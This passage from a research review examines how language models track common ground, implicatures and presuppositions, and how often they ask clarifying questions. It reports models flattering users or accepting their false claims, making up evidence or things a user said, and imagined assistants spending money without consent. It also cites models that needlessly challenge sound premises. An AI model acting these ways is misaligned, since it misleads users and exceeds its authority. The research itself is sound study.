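The same researchers then tested whether giving a model the maps would produce this bias. In Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, each model read part of a conversation with one mention of a landmark highlighted, and had to say whether the giver and the follower had the same landmark in mind. "No" was the right answer for pending and misunderstood mentions alike. Some models received the maps as well. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which did best of five models in preliminary tests, were as follows:

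| Supplied with the dialogue | Answers "yes" | Aligned: correct | Pending: correct | Misunderstood: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| The follower's map | 79.4% | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| A written account of how the maps differ | 71.6% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |

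The model treated a map, which only shows what two people could be talking about, as evidence that they had understood each other. Describing the maps in writing had much the same effect as showing them, so the images were not the main cause of this error. With blank images, the model scored high on the pending and misunderstood mentions because it answered "no" to nearly everything.

Supplying both maps raised overall accuracy from 61% to 74%, but a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 72%. With both maps, the model answered "yes" 72.7% of the time, which was almost exactly the right share, so it did not overestimate agreement overall. But it wrongly answered "yes" to about 1,760 of the 3,642 mentions that were pending or misunderstood, up from about 1,180 without maps.

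The model's average confidence also rose, from 86% to 91%, and for mentions that were not aligned, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 40 points. Reading more of the conversation helped the model much less when it had the maps, which suggests that it relied on them and made less use of how the two people responded to each other.

Results for the other four models varied. With both maps, the share of "yes" answers rose from 48% to 71% for Qwen3-VL-2B, from 28% to 40% for Gemma-3-4B and from 11% to 23% for Gemma-3-12B, but fell from 37% to 23% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Both Gemma models underestimated agreement overall, saying "yes" far less often than they should have. They were also worse at reading the maps. All five are small open models, tested without step-by-step reasoning, and the effect might be weaker or absent in today's leading models. The answer key is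 also uncertain, because it came from GPT-5, which had information about both maps. If GPT-5 missed other misunderstandings as it missed the confusion over the finish, the key marks some wrong "yes" answers as right.

GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, also had trouble with hidden misunderstandings. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 text chats in which one person helped another with the Ubuntu operating system. In one chat, the person seeking help misread the helper's word "try" as part of a command, typed it in, and got the error "try command not found". GPT-4o failed to identify this as the cause of the trouble, but it agreed with human annotators when the misunderstanding was explicit.

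People also find this difficult. When pairs of annotators marked the problematic passages in these chats, their agreement ranged from 44 to 66 out of 100, even when any overlap between the marked passages counted as a match.

### Referring back to common ground

Common ground also has to be available when someone refers back to it later. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 questions about conversations in which people try to meet in a virtual building or find the differences between two pictures. A question might ask for the colour of the sofa in the second house "that I visited". To answer, the model has to put the houses in order and work out which speaker "I" is. Changing "I" to "you" may change the answer. The conversations contain several sofas, so searching for the word "sofa" is not enough.

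People answered 87.5% of the questions correctly in a validation study. Each of the five open models tested (2 to 32 billion parameters) scored 50% or lower on at least one type of question, even when given the whole conversation. The models often merged what the two speakers had said.

The researchers also tried replacing the full conversation with the kinds of record that systems use when a dialogue is too long to reread. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores across the four types of question were:

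| What the model could consult | Meeting in a building | Comparing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 34% | 31% |
| A summary | 24% | 18% |
| The three most relevant excerpts, found by keyword | 21% | 5% |
| A structured list of objects, relations, events and speakers | 31% | 17% |

The structured list came closest to the full conversation because it recorded how things were related and who had mentioned them. It did badly on the pictures because the model often merged the two similar images into one.

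One type of question concerned things a speaker had only implied. If someone asks their partner whether there is a pink towel in the bathroom, the partner can infer that the speaker has seen a bathroom with a pink towel, and may later mention "the bathroom with the pink towel that you had seen". Mohapatra and colleagues found 244 such inferences in the two collections. Models scored only between 10% and 40% on these questions. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason step by step, did best.

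Llama's averages rose considerably, to 51% and 48%, when the researchers added worked examples to its instructions and told it to keep each speaker's information separate. Training it on about 600 questions about artificial dialogues had a similar effect. But when they trained a model to write better records, the records got worse. The training rewarded only correct final answers, so it rewarded poor records when the model consulting them happened to answer correctly and penalised good records when that model misused them.

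The benchmark measures whether a model can find and use information from the dialogue. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully test how models handle assumptions and beliefs. A model could answer every question about the sofas correctly but fail to identify whether the other person had accepted a proposal.

### Drawing an inference and dropping it

A speaker can withdraw an implicature, so a model that infers one must be able to drop it. Suppose Bo asks Aya if there is anything Bo can help with, and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo will infer that Cai needs help. If Aya adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now", Bo should reconsider that inference.

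Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, collected 271 such cases. Among them were 144 short exchanges from existing test sets, which are artificial, and 50 excerpts from real conversations. The researchers asked each model whether the implied statement was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to each answer. Write P(b | u) for the probability that a model gives to the implied belief b after the utterance u, and u× for the remark that withdraws it. The model recognises the implicature if

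P(b | u) > P(not b | u)

and recognises the withdrawal if

P(b | u, u×) < P(b | u).

A model updates its belief correctly if it does both. For the human baseline, people rated how likely each implied statement was, with or without the withdrawal. Dividing the share of correct updates by the share of recognised implicatures shows how often someone who had drawn an inference then moved away from it:

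| | Artificial: drew the inference | Artificial: of those, moved away from it | Real: drew the inference | Real: of those, moved away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81% | 95% | 44% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 77% | 99% | 42% | 95% |

In the artificial exchanges, both models nearly always responded to the withdrawal if they had drawn the inference. In real conversation, their main weakness was missing more than half of the inferences. GPT-5.4 Thinking was also less responsive to withdrawals there, but this result is based on only 22 cases, of which it got 17 right.

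Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. After an irrelevant remark, GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode kept its original answer for 96% of the real excerpts. After a remark that strengthened or withdrew the implicature, it changed its probability in the right direction only about 30% of the time.

The researchers' way of measuring these changes may exaggerate the difference. They could not read GPT-5.4's probabilities directly, so they asked each question ten times and counted the "true" answers. A withdrawal could not lower the count if it was already zero, and nothing could raise it if it was already ten. Keeping a belief was an easier test, since the model only had to stay on the same side of 50%. On the other hand, any fall counts as recognising a withdrawal, so a model that went from 90% sure to 80% would pass even though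 it still treated the implied statement as true.

Models may also give some correct answers without relying much on the conversation. People who say "some" usually imply "not all", and most of the models recognised this reliably. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B judged every "some but not all" statement true even when the researchers removed the utterance. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen 3 4B drew 78% of the inferences in the real excerpts, the same share as people and well above GPT-5.4 Thinking.

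An assistant that misses an implicature will be less helpful. In the dinner exchange, it might suggest another loud restaurant. But treating an implicature as a firm statement can also cause problems, because the assistant may then have no reason to reconsider when the user suggests otherwise in their next message.

### Inferences written down as facts

When models summarize a conversation, they can state an inference as fact. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had professional fact-checkers compare summaries of everyday conversations with the originals. In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue by text message about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is plausible but which neither of them says.

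The researchers call this a circumstantial inference, one that the conversation supports only indirectly. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something that conflicted with the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, an early open model, but only 1% of the errors by BART, an older and smaller model trained to write summaries. BART made far more errors of logic, such as getting a negation wrong. The newer models' errors are probably harder to catch because they fit the rest of the summary.

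Whether such an inference counts as an error depends partly on the summary's purpose. Ferracane and colleagues argue that inferring a family relationship may be reasonable in a summary of casual chat, since speakers leave out what they both know. Inferring that a patient has diabetes because the doctor discussed blood sugar is more serious. In either case, a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell which parts the speakers said.

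Models from 2025 also added plausible beliefs when asked to track what people thought. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used six conversations between a searcher in a building and a director who guides them remotely with an incomplete map. After each of the 1,142 utterances, the models recorded each person's beliefs, goals and commitments. A person had a commitment only if the dialogue showed them explicitly agreeing to do something, while a goal was just an outcome they wanted. People did the same task from the transcripts alone. The researchers compared both sets of records with those of people who had also watched video from the searcher's head camera.

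They distinguished omissions, where a record lacked an update it should have contained, from unsupported beliefs, where it contained something that the video-based record neither confirmed nor contradicted. The totals for the six conversations were:

| Record written by | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 394 | 645 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 930 | 1,510 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 1 | 446 |
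| People with transcripts only | 383 | 233 |

In a poster on the same work at the 2026 SIGDIAL conference, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe a trade-off between omitting things and committing to too much. Gemma omitted almost nothing but often gave the two people contradictory beliefs. Humans omitted about as much as o3-mini did but added far fewer unsupported beliefs. One such belief was that the searcher now had the goal of following the director's instructions. This sounds right, but nothing in the conversation or the video establishes it, and the video-based record shows no new goal at that point.

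The exact counts are unreliable. Each model judged its own records, and Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked the results for one conversation, 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini reported were real, compared with 73% of those Claude reported in its own records and 52% of those it reported in the people's. The human totals are therefore probably too high, and Claude may look worse than the others partly because it reported more false discrepancies. The finding that people added fewer unsupported beliefs still holds, since correcting for Claude's false alarms would probably lower the human count further.

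A model can miss what a speaker meant to suggest and still add something the speaker never meant, so these results are compatible with the implicature study, where models drew too few inferences. The tasks also differed. In that study models judged a given statement, while in the others they wrote a summary or a record, which leaves more room for additions.

### Overhearers and participants

The models in all these tests were overhearers, reading conversations between other people. Li and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, who found that overhearers understood less than the person being spoken to, although they could hear every word. Unlike an overhearer, an assistant can ask a question or show that something was unclear, so it might follow its own conversations better than these scores suggest.

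In other respects the assistant's task is harder, because when it decides whether to pay a deposit, it has only the conversation up to that point. The annotators of the smoking conversation needed B's reply to find out what B had believed when A asked the question, and Common-ToM gave models five utterances from after the moment being judged. In the Map Task experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B judged agreement better when the conversation continued past the mention to the end of that stretch of the route. It recognised only 41% of the aligned cases when the conversation stopped at the mention and there were no maps.

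In a transcript test, the model judges whether B accepted a proposal that A made, whereas an assistant talking with a user makes some of the proposals itself. The test cannot show whether a model would apply the same standard to its own proposals. After offering to pay a deposit, for example, it might carry on as though the user had agreed. To find out, researchers would have to compare how a model judges an exchange it reads with how it behaves when it takes part in the same exchange.

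A model may judge correctly what a user accepted and still not act on that judgement. Asking it whether the user accepted the deposit draws attention to the missing answer. In an ordinary conversation nobody asks, and the model may write the payment instruction without considering whether the user accepted. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their finding as a failure of judgement rather than of interaction.

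Tests on fixed transcripts also rely on the common ground of a single path through the conversation and ignore a system's ability to recover from mistakes, as Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues point out in *Conversational Grounding in LLMs*, a survey of evaluation methods presented at SIGDIAL in 2026. If the assistant had asked, "Shall I pay the deposit?", the user would probably have answered, but the transcript contains no such answer. A model that often infers agreement wrongly would therefore score badly, even if it caused little harm because it always checked before paying. The tests would favour a model that is right nine times out of ten but never checks, although it would spend the user's money without permission in the remaining cases.

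## What do models do when a user takes something for granted?

In the transcript tests, the model took no part in the conversation. In other experiments, it responds to a user who takes a false claim for granted. The model can correct the claim, answer as though it were true, or reply so vaguely that nobody can tell which it has done.

### Triggers and projection

Linguists use the term "trigger" for a word or construction that signals a presupposition. Common triggers include:

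- change-of-state verbs: "Theo stopped smoking" presupposes that Theo used to smoke;
- factive verbs, such as "know", "discover" and "resent": "Voters resent that taxes rose" presupposes that taxes rose;
- possessives, such as "my sister", and definite descriptions: "the king of France" presupposes that France has a king;
- "again": "We'd like to eat at Lupo again" presupposes that the speakers have eaten there before;
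- temporal clauses: "after the chef left" presupposes that the chef left.

A presupposition usually survives when the speaker negates the sentence, turns it into a question or presents it as a mere possibility. Linguists call this projection, and use it to tell presuppositions from ordinary content. Here is the test for a sentence about Lupo, the restaurant in the dinner exchange:

| Sentence | Does Lupo take deposits now? | Did it use to? |
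|---|---|---|
| Lupo has stopped taking deposits. | No | Yes |
| Lupo hasn't stopped taking deposits. | Yes | Yes |
| Has Lupo stopped taking deposits? | Open | Yes |
| Lupo may have stopped taking deposits. | Open | Yes |

An assistant that answers the question with a plain "yes" or "no" accepts the presupposition. To reject it, the assistant has to deny it explicitly, for example by writing "Lupo has never taken deposits."

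### Two different errors

If a user asks "When did Lupo close its car park?" and the car park is open, an assistant that answers "In March" has accepted a false presupposition about the world. It should correct the user and keep track of the fact that the user believed the car park had closed.

A different error is to treat a user's question as a belief. "Has Lupo closed its car park?" presupposes that Lupo had a car park, but not that the car park has closed. An assistant that later writes "since you think the car park is closed" makes this error. A question like "Lupo has closed its car park, right?" falls in between, because it shows which answer the user expects without presupposing it.

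Nearly all the research concerns false presuppositions about the world. KaBLE and similar benchmarks test whether models acknowledge beliefs that users do state, and *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* reports that a model's difficulty with false beliefs can shrink or disappear depending on whether the user writes, for example, "I think" or "I suppose". *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users or flattery of them), comes closer to the second error. Models fail it if they invent, intensify or replace what the user disclosed. In one conversation, the user dreaded telling Elena about some freelance work. The model replied reassuringly that "you told me you once asked her about Solaris freelancing hypothetically", which the user had never said. Here the model invented an event rather than mistaking a question for a belief. How often models make the latter mistake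 remains largely unmeasured.

### False presuppositions about politics

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 German questions that falsely presupposed that a politician had been active at a rival party's conference. The questions combined 23 presupposition triggers with three contexts (a plain question, a negation, and a modal such as "possibly"), a likely or unlikely activity, and eight pairings of parties. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented the fact that its politician Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama 3 8B replied that the AfD had taken it badly and that some members had criticised it as cooperation with a party they reject.

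In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) also tested less absurd false claims, which were about party policies. They took 147 facts about the positions of German parties from an official voting-advice tool. For each fact, they wrote two direct questions, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no", and six loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the fact. For example, the AfD supports permanent border controls within the EU, and one loaded question was whether voters resented the party for not supporting them.

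In both studies, annotators judged whether each response rejected the false presupposition, accommodated it, or was too imprecise to classify:

| | Rival conferences: rejected | Rival conferences: accommodated | Party policies: rejected | Party policies: accommodated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 38% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 50% | 21% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 92% | 10% | 64% |

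Plausibility probably explains much of GPT-4o's drop from 84% to 38%. In the conference study, it accommodated 18% of the likely activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of the unlikely ones, such as karaoke. The trigger mattered less, and its effect showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o accommodated 14% of presuppositions triggered by factive verbs and 4% of those triggered by quantifiers. It rejected presuppositions at almost the same rate in questions, negations and modals, as expected of a system that handles projection. Llama rejected 21% of the false presuppositions in plain questions but only 9% in questions with modals.

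Lachenmaier and colleagues found that the models often failed to reject false presuppositions even when they knew the facts. They tested this knowledge with the direct questions, asking each one three times, which gave six answers per fact. When GPT-4o had got all six right, it rejected the false presupposition in all three of its responses to only 53% of the loaded questions. Even for facts Mistral had got right all six times, its most common pattern was to accommodate the falsehood in every response. Knowledge did help, since GPT-4o accommodated the falsehood in all three responses to 85% of the loaded questions when it had got at most one direct answer right.

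All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models. Neither study scored responses to questions with true presuppositions, so a model that objected to every question would have received a perfect score.

### How far reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to examine a question's assumptions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim to the models in five ways, with presuppositions of rising strength. For the false claim that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years, the five might look like this:

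1. Neutral: "Does swallowed gum stay in the stomach for seven years?"
2. Mild: "I've heard that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years. Is that right?"
3. Unequivocal: "What studies show that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years?"
4. Writing request: "Write an article about how swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years."
5. Writing demand: "Write a report proving that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years, and cite medical journals."

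Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. A correct response disagreed with a false claim or agreed with a true one. The results, averaged over the five versions, were:

| | False claims, little or no reasoning | False claims, reasoning | True claims, little or no reasoning | True claims, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% | 64% | 75% |
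| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% | 87% | 86% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. For Qwen 3 8B, part of the gain may have come from disagreeing more often, since it also did worse on true claims. Reasoning models gave fewer neutral responses, so their wrong answers tended to be confident.

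Agreement still rose with the strength of the presupposition. In response to writing demands, the reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims. This figure partly reflects obedience, because the last two versions tell the model to write something in support of the claim. A model might comply even if it had detected the presupposition.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57% of cases the reasoning expressed uncertainty. In most of those, the model then made a small factual error while gathering support for the claim and built on that error in later steps. In 43% of the 240 responses the model selected or misrepresented evidence, and in about 12% it made evidence up, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

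Newer models show a similar weakness. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers. Models generally pushed back less when the user wanted help than when asked to verify the statement, though the gap was small for two Qwen 3.5 models. Across the requests for help, 65% of responses contained some pushback.

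Much of this pushback was easy to miss. Typically, fewer than half of the responses that pushed back said outright that the statement was wrong, and 29% of all responses to requests for help mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. In a study with 300 people, readers sometimes took a response that pushed back as neutral or even as agreement. So a response that a benchmark counts as a correction may leave the user thinking the assistant has accepted the claim.

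### Working out presuppositions or matching patterns

Conditional sentences are a good test of whether models work out what a speaker presupposes or just react to the trigger. From "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", people conclude that Theo has a wife. Some formal theories predict only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. But a conditional reading seems natural for "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", since John may own a wetsuit only if he dives. The proviso problem is to explain why people drop the condition in the first case and may keep it in the second.

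One proposal is that listeners tend to keep the condition if P(p | A, c) is much higher than P(p | c) and otherwise drop it, where p is the presupposition, A the condition and c the background. Diving makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, but hating sonnets doesn't change how likely someone is to be married. An assistant faces the same choice when it decides what to record. If a user says "If I get Friday off, I'll bring my sister", the assistant can record that the user has a sister, but if the user says "If I take up diving, I'll bring my wetsuit", it should not record that the user has a wetsuit.

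Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, asked models whether the presupposition followed from sentences like these. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older models trained for this kind of judgement, matched the human labels on all 900 original pairs. But the label was always "follows", so a model that always gave that answer would have done as well. The researchers then changed what the trigger applied to, so that the presupposition no longer followed. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" does not imply that Nadia has watched Star Wars. Without further training, the models recognised only 24% to 52% of such changes. After training on a collection of conditionals, all four models in the study got fewer than 4% right when the trigger was "again". Their answers seem to have depended mainly on the presence and position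 of the trigger and little on its content. One exception was Llama 3.2 1B, which got over 80% right on one set of possessives.

Those models are small, and today's assistants would surely confuse the two films less often. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash alongside two small models. The models and 120 people rated how likely the presupposition was in 90 sentences, such as "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister." Another model then checked each model's written reasoning against more than 50 questions drawn from linguistic theory. The models whose ratings were closest to people's often lacked coherent reasoning, and the models that reasoned better gave less human-like ratings.

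Azin and colleagues suggest that success on such tasks may come from surface patterns. For large models, this evidence is weaker than the film test, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its rating, and the judging model agreed with two human annotators only 79% of the time. A stronger test would change the content of the trigger, as in the sentence about Titanic, and test current models on the changed sentences.

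### Politeness or training for approval?

Models often go along with claims they could have corrected. One explanation is that they have learned to accommodate as polite listeners do. Under Lewis's rule, a presupposition becomes established in the conversation if nobody objects, and people have reasons not to object. A correction threatens the other person's face, the positive image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. It also diverts the conversation. People usually respond to the main point of an utterance, which linguists call at-issue content, and let the rest pass. If someone says "Sally, Dave's girlfriend, met the governor", it would be odd to reply "Yes, Sally and Dave are dating." A listener who wanted to respond to the aside would normally signal a change of direction, for example with "Hey, wait a minute".

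Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested whether models also favour the main point. They used 300 sentences like "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous", and split each into its main point and its aside. A model wrote ten replies to each part on its own. The researchers then put the sentence back together and compared how probable the model found each reply as a response to the whole. With r for a reply to the main point, q for a reply to the aside, U for the whole sentence and s for the average log-probability per token, the model's preference for the main point is

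(1/100) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(rᵢ | U) > s(qⱼ | U)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. This is the share of the 100 possible pairs in which the reply to the main point is more probable.

The preference for the second part of the sentence was stronger when the first part was an aside than when "and" joined two equal parts, so it was not just a preference for whatever came last. The models had up to 8 billion parameters. Those that had only learned to predict text showed the effect, and versions trained to follow instructions showed it more strongly. Opening the reply with "Hey, wait a minute" weakened it. These results support the accommodation account only indirectly, because the asides were not false, so the models had nothing to correct.

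The rival explanation is that models go along with a user's mistake because they were trained to win approval. Developers commonly have people compare responses, then train models to produce the kind those people prefer. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that both human raters and models trained on their choices often rated sycophantic responses above truthful corrections. Training on such preferences would reward agreement whether the user stated the mistaken claim or took it for granted.

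Some evidence suggests that approval training is not the only cause. Kim and Misra found the preference for at-issue content in models without such training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also cites work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback were less sensitive to agreement phrasing in survey questions than models without that training.

Other evidence counts against the idea that models go along with false claims only because the claims are background content. If that were the reason, models should resist a false claim that the user states outright. But according to the same paper, sycophancy rises as the user moves from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. *SWAY* (2026) cites a similar finding, with a further increase when the user speaks in the first person. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language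 models* (2023) describes older models that agreed with a user's wrong sums even when they could identify the sums as wrong. The claim was the main point in all these cases, so deference to the user explains them better, whether it comes from approval training or from human habits of saving face.

It is harder to tell those two sources of deference apart. Lachenmaier and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 90% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" and 64% when it was "no". For Mistral, the figures were 80% and 43%. They see a parallel with face-saving, but a general leaning towards "yes" would produce the same result. Someone who asks "Is it true that the AfD supports border controls?" has not committed to an answer, so a "no" hardly threatens their face.

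Politeness need not lead to concession either. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models do when users dispute their claims. The models validated the user in 85% of responses, but they kept their claim in 59% of responses with an apology and 68% of those without one. A polite listener can soften a disagreement and still express it, so politeness better explains diluted pushback than a false answer.

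The gap between verifying a claim and helping with a request is consistent with both accounts. When a student asks for search terms, the false statement is background to the request, but the student also seems to believe it. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to vary whether the user believes the statement independently of whether it is the main point of the message.

Both accounts also assume that the model has detected the problem. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on false presuppositions. Each detection method was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two kinds of question. The confidence of five small open models in their own answers scored 0.50 to 0.58. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.67 at best. Simple classifiers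 that read the models' internal activations scored 0.69 to 0.78. So the models had some information about false premises that did not reach their answers, but it was too weak to identify those premises reliably. Some of their failures probably happened because they did not detect the false premise, which neither politeness nor a wish for approval would explain.

### People accommodate too

These tests may hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Sieker and colleagues cite experiments in which people processed presuppositions faster and less carefully than assertions, and others in which presuppositions were more persuasive. They also note that no comprehensive study has examined how people reply to false presuppositions, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

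The researchers expected people to object in the most blatant cases. Someone who hears "I have to take my dog to the vet" will readily accept that the speaker has a dog, but would doubt a speaker who said "my penguin". The researchers intended the conference questions to be more like the penguin example. It is reasonable to expect people to object, but nobody has tested this on these questions.

A user who asks about a party's policies or a medical claim lacks the authority that people have about their own families, and has often come to the assistant because it should know more. Lachenmaier and colleagues warn that if the assistant answers without objecting to an assumption in the question, the user may wrongly believe that the assumption is common ground.

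Assistants can also question too much. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, complains that when a user has given a diagnosis and wants to know what follows from it, models keep asking whether there was a diagnosis. He offers this as an observation, without measurements, but Wagner's experiments show how it can happen. A model instructed to check premises challenged both sound and false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. When Wagner applied the instruction only to questions that the internal classifier had flagged, the share of challenges that were justified tripled.

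### Presuppositions about the conversation itself

Users also take things for granted about the conversation. In the dinner exchange, the user might write, "Now that you've paid the deposit, can we still cancel?" when the assistant has not paid it. If the assistant only explains the cancellation terms, the user will think the reservation is secure. The assistant should catch this error because it has the record of what it did and needs no outside knowledge.

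Few tests cover such cases. The closest are questions in long-term memory benchmarks about things that never came up. *DeferMem* (2026) describes two of these benchmarks. LongMemEval has 500 questions about long histories of chats with an assistant, and 30 of the questions contain false premises. LoCoMo includes questions that cannot be answered from its conversations between people. *EngramaBench* (2026) also includes fabricated queries among its 150 questions. In each case, the model should recognise that the history does not support an answer. *DiaLong* (2026) instead has a model write false facts about what each speaker in a long dialogue said.

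These questions ask about the history directly, which gives the model a reason to check it. A user who writes "As we agreed, use the saved card" is making a request and mentions the agreement only in passing. Little is known about how often models would accept a false claim of agreement made this way.

The right response also depends on whose agreement the user is presupposing. The user can authorise a payment from their own card, so "As we agreed, use the saved card" may be enough authorisation even if there was no earlier agreement. But if a customer tells an airline's assistant, "As we agreed, you'll waive the change fee", only the airline can make that concession, and accommodating the presupposition would commit it to something it never offered.

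## Do assistants check their understanding before they go on?

Users often leave out something an assistant needs to know, so the assistant has to ask or guess. People in the same position use grounding acts, such as asking what the other person meant or showing that they have understood. Researchers have counted how often language models use these acts and measured what happens when models guess instead.

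### Fewer questions than people

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations in which one person acted as an expert. The experts were supporters talking to people in distress, English teachers talking to students, and persuaders asking for donations to charity. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message in the expert's place, so the model and the person were responding to the same words. GPT-4 then looked for three acts in the messages:

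- a clarification, which checks what the other person meant, as when a teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?";
- a follow-up, which asks for more about something the expert has understood;
- an acknowledgement, such as "I see", which counted only if the message did nothing else.

The table gives the share of the expert's messages that contained each act:

| | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: people | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people | Persuasion: GPT-3.5 |
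|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

Overall, the researchers found that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The size of the gap varied. GPT-3.5 asked nearly as many follow-up questions as the teachers did, and the persuaders hardly ever asked for clarification themselves.

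A model could also ask often but at the wrong moments, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa again to measure how closely GPT-3.5 and people agreed on when to use each act. Kappa averaged 0.11 for follow-ups, 0.11 for acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifications. People often disagreed with each other too, but much less, with an average kappa of about 0.38 on the support conversations.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions had mixed results. In the support conversations, follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, well above the 28% for people. Its agreement with people about where to put follow-ups improved from 0.12 to 0.26, but its few clarifications matched people's no better than chance.

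### The effect of preference training

OpenAI's newer models did worse on this test than an older one. A version of GPT-3.5 trained by an earlier procedure asked follow-up questions in 29% of the support messages, about as often as people, while GPT-4 did so in 12%. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to explain the difference, so Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and repeated the test at ten points in each.

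Training the model for longer to imitate example conversations made no measurable difference to how well its grounding acts matched people's. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. As this training went on, agreement with people fell for all three acts. The correlation between agreement and the amount of training was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

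The model's follow-ups fell from 20% of messages to 16%. Its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, more than the human supporters used, but they became less well placed. In a set of Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preferences, grounding acts became 7% to 12% less frequent, and agreement dropped by about 40%.

The preference data may explain part of this. In UltraFeedback, the collection used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who compares single responses sees the delay a question causes but not the better answer it might lead to. However, the count included questions of every kind, so it does not show that judges disliked useful clarifications. The models were small ones from 2023, and developers have changed their methods since, but the problem could still arise wherever training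 rewards each response separately.

### Logs of real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations in which people used assistants for their own purposes. It draws on 55,344 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, the collection of booking dialogues in which a person plays the assistant.

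They sorted grounding acts into three groups:

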